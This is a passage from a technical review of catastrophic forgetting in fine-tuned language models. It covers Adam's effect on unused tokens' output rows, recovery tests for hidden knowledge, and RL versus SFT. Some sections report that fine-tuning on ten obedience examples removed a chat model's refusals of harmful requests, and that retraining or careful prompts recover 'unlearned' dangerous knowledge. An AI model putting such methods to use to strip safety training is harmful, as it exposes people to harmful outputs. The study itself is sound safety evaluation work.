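The sixth model, Pythia-160M, collapsed at the learning rate chosen for it. Its forgetting exceeded 3 nats, and freezing the output weights made this slightly worse. At a much lower learning rate, the same kind of freeze removed 68.8% of the forgetting.

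Although the matched comparison suggests that the output embeddings are the main cause of forgetting, freezing one of the larger-gradient groups in the rest of the model removed even more of it (37% to 57%) in four of the five stable models. Those groups contained several times as many weights, and freezing them reduced new learning by 9% to 41%. In TinyLlama, the shares of forgetting attributed to just three groups add up to 122%, so these shares must overlap. The experiment therefore shows that the output embeddings account for much of the forgetting that can be prevented without reducing new learning, but it does not show that the forgetting is located there.

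The output embeddings clearly mattered much less for English instruction data than they did for Korean. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned three models on Alpaca, a set of English instructions and answers, freezing the MLPs removed 28% to 45% of the forgetting and 4% to 15% of the learning. Freezing the output embeddings removed less than 3% of the forgetting in the two Pythia models and 11.6% in Qwen. These tests didn't match the number of frozen weights, so the size of the MLPs may explain part of the gap.

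### How softmax and Adam move the rows of unused tokens

Han and colleagues explain the Korean result by what happens to tokens that the new data never uses. A token's score is z_t = h·w_t, where h is the model's last activation and w_t is the token's row in the output embeddings. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities, p_t = e^(z_t) / Σ e^(z_j). If the actual next token is y, the loss is −ln p_y, and its gradient for each row is

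- (p_t − 1)h for the actual next token
- p_t h for every other token.

At each position in the text, training moves the row of the actual next token towards h and all the other rows away from it. It pushes the row of a token that is common in the new data in both directions, but it only pushes the row of a token that never appears away. Each push is tiny, because the model gives an English word almost no probability in the middle of a Korean sentence. But the pushes add up, because they happen at every position and point in similar directions, since the activations for different pieces of Korean text have a lot in common. Input embeddings don't have this problem, because a row gets a gradient only when its token appears in the text.

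With plain gradient descent, these tiny gradients would produce tiny steps. Adam rescales them. Its step is

η · m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε (epsilon) is a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient is 10⁻⁷ at every step, then m and √v are both 10⁻⁷, and the step is

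η · 10⁻⁷ / (10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁸) ≈ 0.91η.

A steady gradient a thousand times larger would move the weight by almost exactly η, so the tiny gradient produces a nearly full-sized step. If the gradient instead alternated between 10⁻⁷ and −10⁻⁷, m would stay near zero and the weight would hardly move.

Consistent steps also add up faster. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) points out that displacement grows in proportion to the number of steps when updates keep the same sign, but only to its square root when the signs fluctuate. After 120 steps of equal size, the displacement would be 120 step lengths in the first case and about 11 in the second. Han and colleagues tracked weights over 120 steps and found that, for those with the smallest gradients, the net displacement was 67% to 90% of the total distance travelled. A random walk would give about 9%. This measurement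 covered the whole model, so it doesn't isolate the output embeddings.

Adding the same vector to every output row leaves all the probabilities unchanged, provided the model has a separate input matrix, as Kar (2026) notes in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*. The probabilities change in training because the rows of tokens in the new data are also pushed back towards h, so the unused tokens become less probable relative to them. Kar trained a small model in which half the vocabulary never occurred. With one common setting of Adam, the unused tokens ended up roughly a million times less probable than under gradient descent with momentum. The gap disappeared with Coupled Adam, a variant from *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) that gives all tokens a shared estimate of gradient size. Kar's model was synthetic and trained from scratch, so the result supports the mechanism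 but doesn't measure how much forgetting it causes in a large language model.

*A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) provides more direct evidence that the optimiser affects forgetting. Its experiments varied only Adam's stored average of past gradients and kept the starting model, the batch and the size of the first step fixed. Changing this average changed how much the model retained.

### Raising epsilon for the output matrix only

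The formula suggests a simple remedy. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the weight with a gradient of 10⁻⁷ takes a step of

η · 10⁻⁷ / (10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁴) ≈ 0.001η,

so it almost stops. Rows of tokens that are common in the new data have larger gradients and keep more of their step. Han and colleagues raised ε for the output matrix and left it at 10⁻⁸ everywhere else. This requires no old data, no list of tokens and no extra memory.

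They tested it on Korean with eight models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters. In the seven stable settings, it removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting without reducing new learning. In Qwen, forgetting fell from 0.629 to 0.202 nats. Two other methods gave similar reductions in these settings wherever Han and colleagues tried them. One froze the rows of tokens that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the new data, and the other updated a row only when its token appeared in the current batch. This is good evidence that the benefit comes from keeping those rows fixed. *Continual Learning Optimizations for Auto-regressive Decoder of Multilingual ASR systems* (2024) reports a smaller gain from the same idea in the speech model Whisper. Freezing the embeddings of tokens that Esperanto doesn't use reduced the English word error rate from 15.46% to 14.96%.

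The headline range somewhat overstates the benefit. Pythia-410M's figure of 43.8% comes from three seeds. With six seeds it fell to 32.7%, and new learning was 7% lower than in the ordinary runs. A benchmark check on Pythia-6.9B, which used mathematics data, a little replay and a smaller increase in ε, also overstates it. The average loss over five tests fell from 3.2 points to 0.5, but this includes a four-point gain over the original model on LAMBADA. On the other four tests, the average loss fell from 3.8 points to 1.7, which is still a worthwhile improvement.

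Raising ε doesn't help when training collapses. At a learning rate of 0.00003, it removed 73.2% of Pythia-160M's forgetting. But at 0.0003, forgetting was 3.1 nats in the ordinary run and 3.8 with raised ε. Engineers should therefore tune the learning rate first, judging each rate by forgetting as well as learning. Han and colleagues chose rates by learning alone, and they acknowledge that one of their Korean runs learned 0.6% more but forgot roughly four times as much.

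LoRA usually leaves the output matrix frozen. When Han and colleagues also trained that matrix in a LoRA run on Qwen, forgetting rose from 0.12 to 2.82 nats, and raising ε removed 91% of it. On the English Alpaca data, by contrast, raising ε for the output matrix removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting. Raising it for the rest of the model removed about a third in two models, but one of them learned 6.7% less.

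### Why repairing the rows afterwards fails

In three models trained on Korean, 66% to 81% of the squared movement of the unused tokens' rows was in a single shared direction. Han and colleagues tried subtracting different amounts of that shared movement after training, but the best result in each model reversed only 0.7% to 4.6% of the forgetting. Subtracting all of it removed 8% to 134% of the new learning, where a figure above 100% means that the model predicted Korean worse than before training.

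When they instead removed the rest of the rows' movement, forgetting became 1.6 to 2.4 times as large. They conclude that the remaining movement had been compensating for the shared movement. Editing the weights after training therefore either removes the shared movement, which leaves the compensation with nothing to offset, or removes the compensation itself, much as restoring b alone spoils the two-weight model.

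Freezing the rows shows that their movement leads to forgetting, yet subtracting the shared push from the fine-tuned model barely reduces the forgetting. Some of it must therefore come from how other weights adapt while the rows are moving. Han and colleagues looked for signs of this in the rest of the model, but their result was inconclusive.

The 5% limit applies to edits of selected rows. Moving every weight in Qwen partway back to its original value reversed 11% to 81% of the forgetting, but also removed 1% to 30% of the learning.

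### Ranking datasets by counting tokens

If unused tokens cause much of the forgetting, an engineer can estimate the risk of a dataset before training on it. Han and colleagues' measure, vocabulary deficiency, is the share of positions in a sample of old text whose token occurs fewer than 1,000 times in the new data (here, 40 million tokens). To compute it, the engineer splits both texts with the model's own tokenizer and counts how often each token occurs in the new data. If 6,320 of 10,000 old positions contain tokens below the threshold, the deficiency is 63.2%.

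| New data | Deficiency (Pythia) | Forgetting, Pythia-410M | Forgetting, Pythia-1.4B | Deficiency (Qwen) | Forgetting, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 33.9% | 0.043 | 0.056 | 50.6% | 0.026 |
| Code | 55.9% | 0.080 | 0.083 | 52.5% | 0.181 |
| Korean | 63.2% | 0.657 | 0.512 | 61.3% | 0.626 |

The measure ranks the three datasets correctly for each model. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because three datasets have only six possible orders and the same three appear each time. The learning rates also differed, with Pythia-410M trained on code at 0.00003 and on Korean at 0.0001. When it trained on code at 0.0001, it forgot 0.325 nats, which shrinks the gap in forgetting between code and Korean from about eightfold to twofold.

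Vocabulary deficiency is not a good way to predict the amount of forgetting or to compare models. Across ten combinations of model and data, its rank correlation with forgetting was 0.60, below the 0.7 threshold Han and colleagues had set in advance. It is most useful for choosing between datasets for one model and for deciding whether raising ε is likely to be worth trying.

### Why studies blame different components

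Han and colleagues attribute the disagreement between earlier studies largely to correlational measures. This criticism applies to *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026), which attributes forgetting to early attention layers and middle MLPs mostly because those components changed most. The study also reports fine-tuning ten closed models without explaining how, so it deserves little weight.

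Other studies ran freezing tests and still got conflicting results. In *Investigating Catastrophic Forgetting During Continual Training for Neural Machine Translation*, Gu and Feng (2020) found that freezing the output layer protected general translation best, without harming translation in the new subject. When they trained only one type of component at a time, training the MLPs gave the best adaptation to the new subject but also caused more forgetting. Their output-layer result fits the later findings on Korean well.

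*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that changes to the lower layers cause forgetting. The researchers taught a model facts about one group of invented people, then about a second group. They first suspected the lower layers because of the angles between weight updates, which is correlational evidence. Freezing those layers and the input embeddings then raised accuracy on questions about the first group from 11% to 44%. But when Han and colleagues froze the bottom six layers of Qwen during Korean training, forgetting got 2.5% worse and learning fell by 11.4%. The data may explain the difference, since questions about the second group use much the same tokens as questions about the first and so leave few output rows unused. Freezing the output rows in the invented-people experiment would test this.

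In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) taught a model that handles images and text five new skills in turn. Training only the MLPs lowered scores on other tasks by 15.7 points, while training only attention lowered them by 0.6 points and taught the new skills somewhat less well. The larger number of weights in the MLPs can't fully explain this difference, because training two of the three MLP matrices and freezing the last, which writes to the residual stream, lowered the other scores by only 2.1 points with almost no loss of learning. These comparisons kept the output embeddings frozen, so they can't show whether MLPs cause more forgetting than output embeddings do.

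In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model new facts. Its accuracy on old facts that weren't part of this training was 78% when only the MLPs were trained and 93% when only attention was trained. However, the attention-only model learned just 1% of the new facts, compared with 94% for the MLP-only model, and may have forgotten less for that reason. *From Parameters to Data* (2026) froze the MLPs and 90% of attention heads, and its model scored 67.5 on the MMLU exam questions, compared with 56.3 after full fine-tuning, but the comparison didn't control for the number of trained weights.

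Forgetting may also have more than one mechanism. Kaplan and colleagues found that new facts about invented places with city-like names damaged knowledge of real cities, while facts about random identifiers did almost no damage, even with a million of them. Unused tokens don't readily explain this difference. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) analyses another possible mechanism, in which learning new facts shifts the activations for all the old facts in the same direction.

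Two results from Korean instruction data remain unexplained. Freezing attention removed 42.7% of the forgetting in Pythia-410M and 30.2% in Pythia-1.4B while barely reducing learning. Raising ε for the output matrix had a similar effect (29.8% and 33.1%), but freezing the whole matrix made forgetting slightly worse in both models. Han and colleagues suggest that a full freeze also stops the rows of common tokens from compensating for other changes. This explanation is incomplete at best, because when they trained TinyLlama on ordinary Korean text, freezing the whole matrix worked as well as raising ε (47.0% and 47.2%). Freezing the rows of rare and common tokens separately, alongside an equal number of attention weights, would help explain both results.

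## Testing whether knowledge was erased or only hidden

A freezing test can show which weights caused an apparent loss of knowledge, but not whether the model still stores that knowledge. If it does, a little further training may bring the facts back. Otherwise, the engineer has to teach them again or return to an earlier checkpoint.

### The recovery test

The engineer collects questions that the reference model answered correctly and splits them at random into two halves, then briefly trains the fine-tuned model on the first half and tests it on the second. This training can restore the general ability to answer questions of this kind, but it can't teach facts that appear only in the second half. If accuracy on the second half recovers, those facts were probably still in the weights after the original fine-tuning.

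Zheng and colleagues ran this test on a model they had pretrained on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six details, such as a birthday, a university and an employer. The model then learned to answer questions about people from this group, and later questions about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 steps of training on the new people, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. By then the model had seen at most 7,200 of the 120,000 new questions.

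They took checkpoints from throughout training, trained each one for a single pass over half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Recovered accuracy was near 100% for the checkpoint after those 150 steps and 96% for the one at the end of the new task, more than 60,000 steps later. They call this "spurious forgetting" because the model had mostly lost the ability to use its knowledge in answers, not the knowledge itself.

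The gap between 10% and 96% is approximate because the two figures use different scores. The 10% is the average probability of the right answer's first token, while the 96% is the share of answers that were entirely right. Still, a model without the facts could hardly get 96% of full answers right. An unstable start to training doesn't explain the collapse, since the collapse also occurred at much lower learning rates, though later.

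### Separating recovery from relearning

Retraining can also raise the score by teaching the model something new. Some old questions may give away the answers to others, and on a multiple-choice test the model may learn what right answers tend to look like. The engineer therefore gives the same retraining to two other models. One is a control that never had the knowledge, and the other is the reference model, which shows the highest score to expect. The share of the knowledge that came back is then

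recovered share = (fine-tuned − control) / (reference − control),

where each term is a model's accuracy on the held-out questions after retraining. If the fine-tuned model scores 80%, the control 30% and the reference model 90%, the share is 50/60, or 83%.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, studied unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, such as how to make a weapon. They designed their test to rule out relearning. One of their datasets paired random names with random birth years, so learning one answer could not help with another. They retrained models on 628 questions and tested them on 157 others. A control model that had never seen the birth years before retraining reached at most 31.2% on the held-out questions, against 25% for guessing among four options. That was the best result from a search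 over learning rates, so some of the extra six points may be luck. The control should therefore go through the same search as the model under test.

They also built a model in which they knew the facts were hidden. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and ran the unlearning on the second half. Accuracy on the birthdays it was supposed to forget fell from 98% to 35%, although the layers that had learned them hadn't changed. Retraining on some of those birthdays raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. This shows that the test can find hidden knowledge, which matters most when it finds none in the real model.

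Some well-known results lack these controls. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) retrained two unlearned versions of a 6-billion-parameter model on the forgotten text. Accuracy on that text returned to about 77%, close to the original 78.9%, but this test can't separate recovering hidden knowledge from learning it again. Their tests that retrained on unrelated text separate the two better, and accuracy improved more slowly in those tests.

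A safety experiment by Zheng and colleagues has a similar gap. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples containing instructions to be absolutely obedient lowered its refusal score on harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten examples of refusals then raised the score to about 99%, so the original safety training may have survived. But refusing is easy to learn, and a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. Giving the same ten refusals to a model without safety training, and adding harmless requests to the test, would help show whether the original training survived.

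The speed of relearning has the same problem. Deeb and Roger point out that a quick return to the old score means little without a baseline for how quickly a model learns similar facts it never knew.

### Forgetting that reverses without old data

Old facts can return without any retraining on them. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* reports this in an eight-layer transformer that had learned facts about two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. For each kind of fact, such as birthplace or employer, the researchers drew group A's answers from one half of the possible answers and group B's from the other half. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

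Accuracy on group A fell to 53% by step 30, rose back to 93% and then slowly declined to 75%, although nobody from group A appeared in the new data. Accuracy on group B barely changed during the initial drop. When the new people's answers came from both halves, there was no sudden drop, and accuracy on the old facts declined slowly to 94% after 1,000 steps.

In a version of the model without MLPs, accuracy on group A fell further, to 12%. Changing the learning rate and batch size moved the low point between step 34 and step 100, but by then the model had always learned 36% to 44% of the new facts. With fewer new people, the low point came later in the model's learning of their facts. An engineer who tests a single checkpoint could therefore test a model at its low point and conclude that the damage was permanent.

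### How a shared shift hides old facts

The same collapse, recovery and slow decline occur in a very small network, an associative memory that maps keys to values. Each key represents a question (a person's name and the detail asked for), and each value is its answer. The network needs three ingredients to behave this way.

The first is shared structure in the keys. Questions about birthplaces are much alike apart from the name, so each key has a common part and an individual part:

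k = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e.

Here μ is a unit vector shared by every fact, e is a separate random unit vector for each fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the dot product of any two keys is close to α.

The network multiplies a key by a matrix W₁ to get a hidden state h, normalises h, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get a score for each answer. One step of training on a new fact b changes W₁ by −η · δ_b · k_bᵀ, where η is the learning rate and δ_b is the gradient of the loss with respect to that fact's hidden state. An old fact a isn't in the training data, but its hidden state also depends on W₁, so it moves by

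Δh_a = −η (k_b · k_a) δ_b ≈ −ηα δ_b.

The last expression is the same for every old fact, so all the old hidden states move together.

The second factor is that the new answers are concentrated in one region, here the second half of the vocabulary. Training on each new fact pushes the model towards that fact's answer, and these individual pushes largely cancel when averaged. But they all shift the model towards the second half of the vocabulary and away from the first, and this shared shift adds up. If the new answers come from both halves, the shift mostly cancels too.

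Suppose the correct birthplaces are Paris for Anna and Rome for Ben. The model scores Paris, Rome and Tokyo at 5, 1 and 2 for Anna, and at 1, 5 and 2 for Ben. If fine-tuning on people born in Asia adds 4 to Tokyo's score for everyone, Tokyo ranks first for both with a score of 6. But Paris still ranks above Rome for Anna and below it for Ben, so subtracting the shift restores both answers. In the small network, accuracy on group A fell to 17%, but for 93% of its facts the right answer still ranked first within its own half.

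The slow decline, which the researchers call erosion, happens because the approximation treats any two keys as overlapping by exactly α. Real overlaps vary, so each new fact moves some old facts slightly more than others. Suppose these small movements eventually lower Anna's score for Paris to 3 and raise her score for Rome to 4. Subtracting the shared shift would then leave the wrong answer. When the small network got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the most similar key about twice as often as that of a random new fact.

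### Why normalisation withdraws the shift

Normalisation, the third ingredient, explains why the old facts come back. It gives every hidden state the same length, so a larger shared shift shrinks the part that identifies the individual fact. If the shift has length s and the individual part has length σ at right angles to it, the individual part makes up σ/√(s² + σ²) of the normalised length. This fraction is 100% when there is no shift and 45% when the shift is twice as long as the individual part.

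Early in fine-tuning, the individual parts of the new facts point to wrong answers. Shrinking these parts reduces the loss, so training increases the shift that the new and old facts share. Once the model has learned the new facts, their individual parts point to the right answers and the shift interferes with them, so training reduces it. As the shift shrinks, the old facts become readable again.

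The researchers derive an equation for the speed at which the shift grows:

ds/dt = α√d · σ(σ·g_shared − s·g_own) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2).

Here d is the number of dimensions. The term g_shared measures how strongly the shared direction favours the right new answers over the model's current predictions, and g_own measures the same for the individual parts. At first g_shared is positive and g_own is negative, so both terms make s grow. Later g_shared is close to zero, because the model's predictions already fall in the correct half. By then g_own is positive, so s shrinks. Without normalisation the equation becomes ds/dt = α · g_shared, which has no term to shrink s. In that version of the network, the old facts never returned.

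The reversal takes time because individual facts are slow to learn. With 128 new facts and α = 0.5, each fact's own error affects its hidden state with a weight of 1/128, while the average error across all the facts has a weight of 0.5, 64 times as large.

Recovery is also incomplete. The pull to reverse the shift weakens as the errors on the new facts disappear, and the second matrix keeps some of its bias towards the new answers. Erosion continues because nothing in the training reverses the small individual movements.

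### Removing the shift from trained models

To test the explanation in the transformer, the researchers measured how much fine-tuning had changed the scores for each old fact and subtracted the average change. At the low point, this raised accuracy on group A from 53% to 99%, which is strong evidence that the shared shift was necessary for the collapse. The subtraction isn't a practical repair because it requires the original scores for the old facts.

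They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open pretrained model, and tracked 422 real facts, 87% of which it originally got right. One run taught it about 250 invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages. The other taught it the manufacturers of real products. No new answer began with the same token as the answer to a tracked fact. At several checkpoints, they calculated ΔW for each matrix in the transformer's layers and subtracted its leading singular channel, where the theory predicts most of the shared shift will be.

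| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, channel removed | New facts, as trained | New facts, channel removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random channel of the same size left accuracy on the old facts unchanged, so the effect was specific to the channel the edit removed, even though that channel held only about 15% of a typical update's squared norm. The edit also removed much of the new learning, but it did more than return the model to an earlier point in training. With the channel removed, the products model's accuracy was 66% on the new facts and 79% on the old ones. When ordinary training first reached 66% on the new facts, accuracy on the old ones was only 72%.

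Han and colleagues made a similar edit to the output embeddings, which reversed less than 5% of the forgetting caused by training on Korean. This is compatible with the OLMo result because the OLMo edit changed the attention and MLP matrices, not the output embeddings, and was meant to restore short factual answers rather than the original loss on ordinary text.

Accuracy on the old facts partly recovered by itself in the run with invented people but kept falling in the run with real products, so an engineer can't count on further training to bring old facts back. The researchers suggest that a product's name hints at its type of manufacturer, so the shared direction remains useful and training never removes it. This is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in subject and in the number of possible answers, and the experiment used only one pretrained model. Keeping the new answers separate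 from the old ones also makes a collapse more likely. In ordinary fine-tuning the answers will often overlap, and slow erosion may then account for more of the loss.

### Changed prompts and probes

Changing the prompt can reveal hidden knowledge without retraining. In *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained models on several language tasks, one after another, and sampled 100 questions per task that each model had stopped answering correctly. Adding a meaningless string of tokens to the prompt brought back the right answer in more than 90% of cases.

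This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The search was run separately for each question, and it targeted either the right answer or the first fifth of a correct explanation. Some of the tasks have only two or three possible answers, so the search might find a string that produces the right one even in a model that never learned the task. Searching in the same way for strings that produce wrong answers would show how well the search can produce answers the model hasn't learned.

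In another test, the researchers gave the models the beginning of a correct explanation. A 13-billion-parameter model needed the first 30% to 40% of the explanation to return to its old accuracy. But they also found that anything beyond the first 20% could reveal information about the answer, so the partial recovery with 20% or less is better evidence that the ability survived.

A model may still hold knowledge that changing the prompt fails to recover. Xu and colleagues found that brief retraining restored some badly damaged models when neither special prompts nor five worked examples could.

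Probes can also find hidden knowledge, and much of the evidence comes from image classifiers. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, use "shallow forgetting" for a loss in the network's own answers and "deep forgetting" for a loss that remains even when they train a new probe on its activations. Replaying a few old images prevented most deep forgetting, but it took far more images to prevent shallow forgetting. Pretrained networks showed almost no deep forgetting. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) found that a probe could often still identify a class of images after unlearning had reduced the network's own accuracy on it to zero.

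In *Lost or Hidden?* (2026), a linear correction to the activations of image classifiers restored most of the accuracy of probes for an old task. The remaining gap suggests that some information had really degraded. Because a probe itself learns from the labels, the engineer should test it on held-out examples, as with retraining, and compare it with a probe trained on a model that never learned the task.

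A failed probe is weak evidence that knowledge was erased, because a probe reads only the activations produced by a particular prompt, and a model can store a fact in its weights without activating it. Deeb and Roger cite models unlearned with RMU, a method that disrupts activations on dangerous subjects. Probes on those models performed poorly, but people could still extract the knowledge with carefully written prompts.

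Hidden knowledge may not last indefinitely. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* trained transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that no longer used some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing text with the missing rules, but remained able to interpret them in a prompt for many times longer. The number of steps before the models stopped using the rules was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the number before they could no longer interpret them was inversely proportional to its square. At a tenth of the learning rate, the first change would therefore take ten times as many steps and the second a hundred times as many. A bilingual model fine-tuned on one language showed a similar delay.

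### Using the result

If the recovery test succeeds, training on a small sample of old data is a sensible first repair, but it may not restore every fact. A recovered score of 96% still leaves 40 wrong answers in every 1,000, and they may all concern the same subject. Retraining mainly reverses the damage that the forgotten facts share. In the small associative memory, mixing 16 of the 128 old facts into the new training raised the lowest accuracy on the others from 17% to 50%, but their final accuracy only from 54% to 62%. Comparing the repaired model with the reference model item by item shows which facts are still missing and need to be taught again.

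If the test doesn't recover the knowledge, the knowledge may be gone, or the retraining may have been too short or used the wrong learning rate. Deeb and Roger tested a model whose developers had trained it to resist fine-tuning on harmful material. After a wide search over learning rates and training lengths, they got it to the same accuracy as the original model after fine-tuning. They also warn that the test could miss hidden facts if each one is stored in a different place, because recovering some wouldn't expose the rest.

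The same caution applies when a developer says that unlearning has removed a dangerous ability. For facts that a model had learned in pretraining, Deeb and Roger found that retraining brought three unlearning methods back to at least 88% of the original model's accuracy, so most of the knowledge was still there. That figure includes correct guesses, but the conclusion holds after adjusting for them. If the original model scored 80% on four-option questions, a model that only guessed would have 31% of its accuracy, and one at 88% would have recovered about 83% of the knowledge above chance.

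Unlearning appeared to work better on the invented birthdays, which the model had learned in fine-tuning. With two of the three methods, the model had less than 35% of its original accuracy after retraining. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, that is about the same accuracy as the control, which had never seen them. A developer who tests unlearning only on facts added by fine-tuning may therefore overestimate how well it removes knowledge learned in pretraining.

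The test is harder to apply to skills than to facts. Training on some programming problems helps with others, so a higher score on the held-out problems could reflect new learning. The best control would be a similar model that was never trained on the relevant material, but an auditor will rarely have one. If anyone can download the weights, though, it matters less whether the skill was hidden or relearned. If a few hundred examples are enough to bring the skill back, the developer's safety case can't rely on its removal.

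## Predicting how much a training method will make a model forget

The tests described so far detect forgetting only after training, and they need questions about the old abilities. In contrast, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, claim that engineers can predict forgetting from the new task alone. Their predictor is the KL divergence of the fine-tuned model π from the reference model π₀, averaged over prompts x from the new task:

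E[ D( π₀(·|x) ‖ π(·|x) ) ].

They argue that the larger this number is, the more the model forgets, whatever the training method, and that models trained with on-policy RL forget less than those trained with SFT because RL keeps the number smaller. A reliable predictor of this kind would be very useful, because nobody can test every old ability of a language model, while the new task's prompts are always available.

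### Why RL tends to stay close to the reference model

SFT minimises

−E[ ln π(y|x) ], with each answer y taken from a teacher,

where the teacher is whatever source supplied the example answers. RL minimises

−E[ A(x, y) · ln π(y|x) ], with each answer y sampled from the current model.

A is the advantage, an answer's reward relative to those of other answers to the same prompt. A wrong answer usually has a negative advantage, so RL makes it less likely. RL therefore differs from SFT in where the answers come from and in its use of negative examples.

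When a prompt has several right answers, the source of the answers matters. For example, if a prompt asks for a prime number between 10 and 16, both 11 and 13 are correct. The table shows a reference model and three ways of reaching 99% accuracy.

| | 11 | 13 | 15 (wrong) | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Nearest solution | 0.792 | 0.198 | 0.010 | 1.61 |
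| RL in small steps | 0.958 | 0.032 | 0.010 | 1.72 |
| SFT, teacher always answers 13 | 0.010 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 3.20 |

The nearest solution keeps the reference model's preference for 11 over 13. RL ends up close to it because both primes earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the one the model rarely gives. The RL row assumes that training adjusts the scores of the three answers directly. SFT trains the model to copy the teacher, so how far the model moves depends on the labels. If the teacher always answered 11, the divergence would be only 1.83 nats.

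Shenfeld and colleagues prove a stronger result, that RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the solution with the lowest KL divergence. Their proof assumes that each training step discards the wrong answers and then fits the model almost exactly to the rest. But ordinary RL takes small gradient steps, and in the example it strengthens 11 more than 13 because it samples 11 more often. The proof also uses the divergence in the opposite direction, D(π‖π₀), and requires a geometric condition that neural networks generally don't meet. It supports the idea that RL tends towards nearby solutions, but experiments have to confirm this.

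### The experiments behind the claim

Shenfeld and colleagues compared forgetting under SFT and under RL with no KL penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can in a simulator, and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. For each method, they trained many models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between new and old abilities. As performance on the new task improved, old abilities stayed nearly constant with RL but declined with SFT, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

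RL on language models takes a lot of compute, so the cause of forgetting was studied in a toy setting with a small network. The network had to show whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the same kind, so for an image of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct. It had also learned to recognise clothing, and its loss of accuracy on clothing was the measure of forgetting. About 500 versions were trained with each method, including SFT with two different sets of labels.

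When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against KL divergence, RL and both kinds of SFT followed the same curve. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The fit was weaker for the language models (R² = 0.71), which they attribute to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, but other causes of forgetting could also weaken it.

The best evidence comes from a toy experiment in which researchers could calculate, among all labellings that were always correct, the one closest to the original network's outputs. SFT on these labels forgot less than RL did, and SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off. So SFT can preserve old abilities if its labels are close enough to what the model already does, at least in this small network.

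Other measurements predicted forgetting less well in the toy setting:

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| KL, reference model first | 0.96 |
| KL, fine-tuned model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Activation change | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

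Weight change was, unsurprisingly, a poor predictor of forgetting, since weights can move a long way without affecting the output. Sparse weight updates didn't explain RL's advantage either, since the sparsity came from bf16 rounding. The direction of the KL divergence made little difference here.

### Negative examples or the model's own answers

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also found that RL causes little forgetting in models that handle images and text (*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*). They attributed this to the form of RL's gradient updates. Shenfeld and colleagues interpreted this explanation as a claim about negative examples and tested it on the chemistry questions with four methods.

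| Source of answers | Correct answers only | Correct and incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Outside source | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce trains only on the model's own correct answers, and it preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. SimPO trains on both correct and incorrect answers written by other models, and it caused about as much forgetting as SFT. At the same accuracy, the two on-policy methods, 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO, also had lower KL divergence than SimPO and SFT. This is good evidence that RL doesn't need negative examples to preserve old abilities. The SimPO result is harder to interpret, because its loss function also differs from RL's in other ways.

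Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks and measured the average drop in score on the other two tasks and on mathematics and safety tests. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model generated the answers used for SFT. The table gives changes in percentage points for the larger models. A negative drop is an improvement.

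| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
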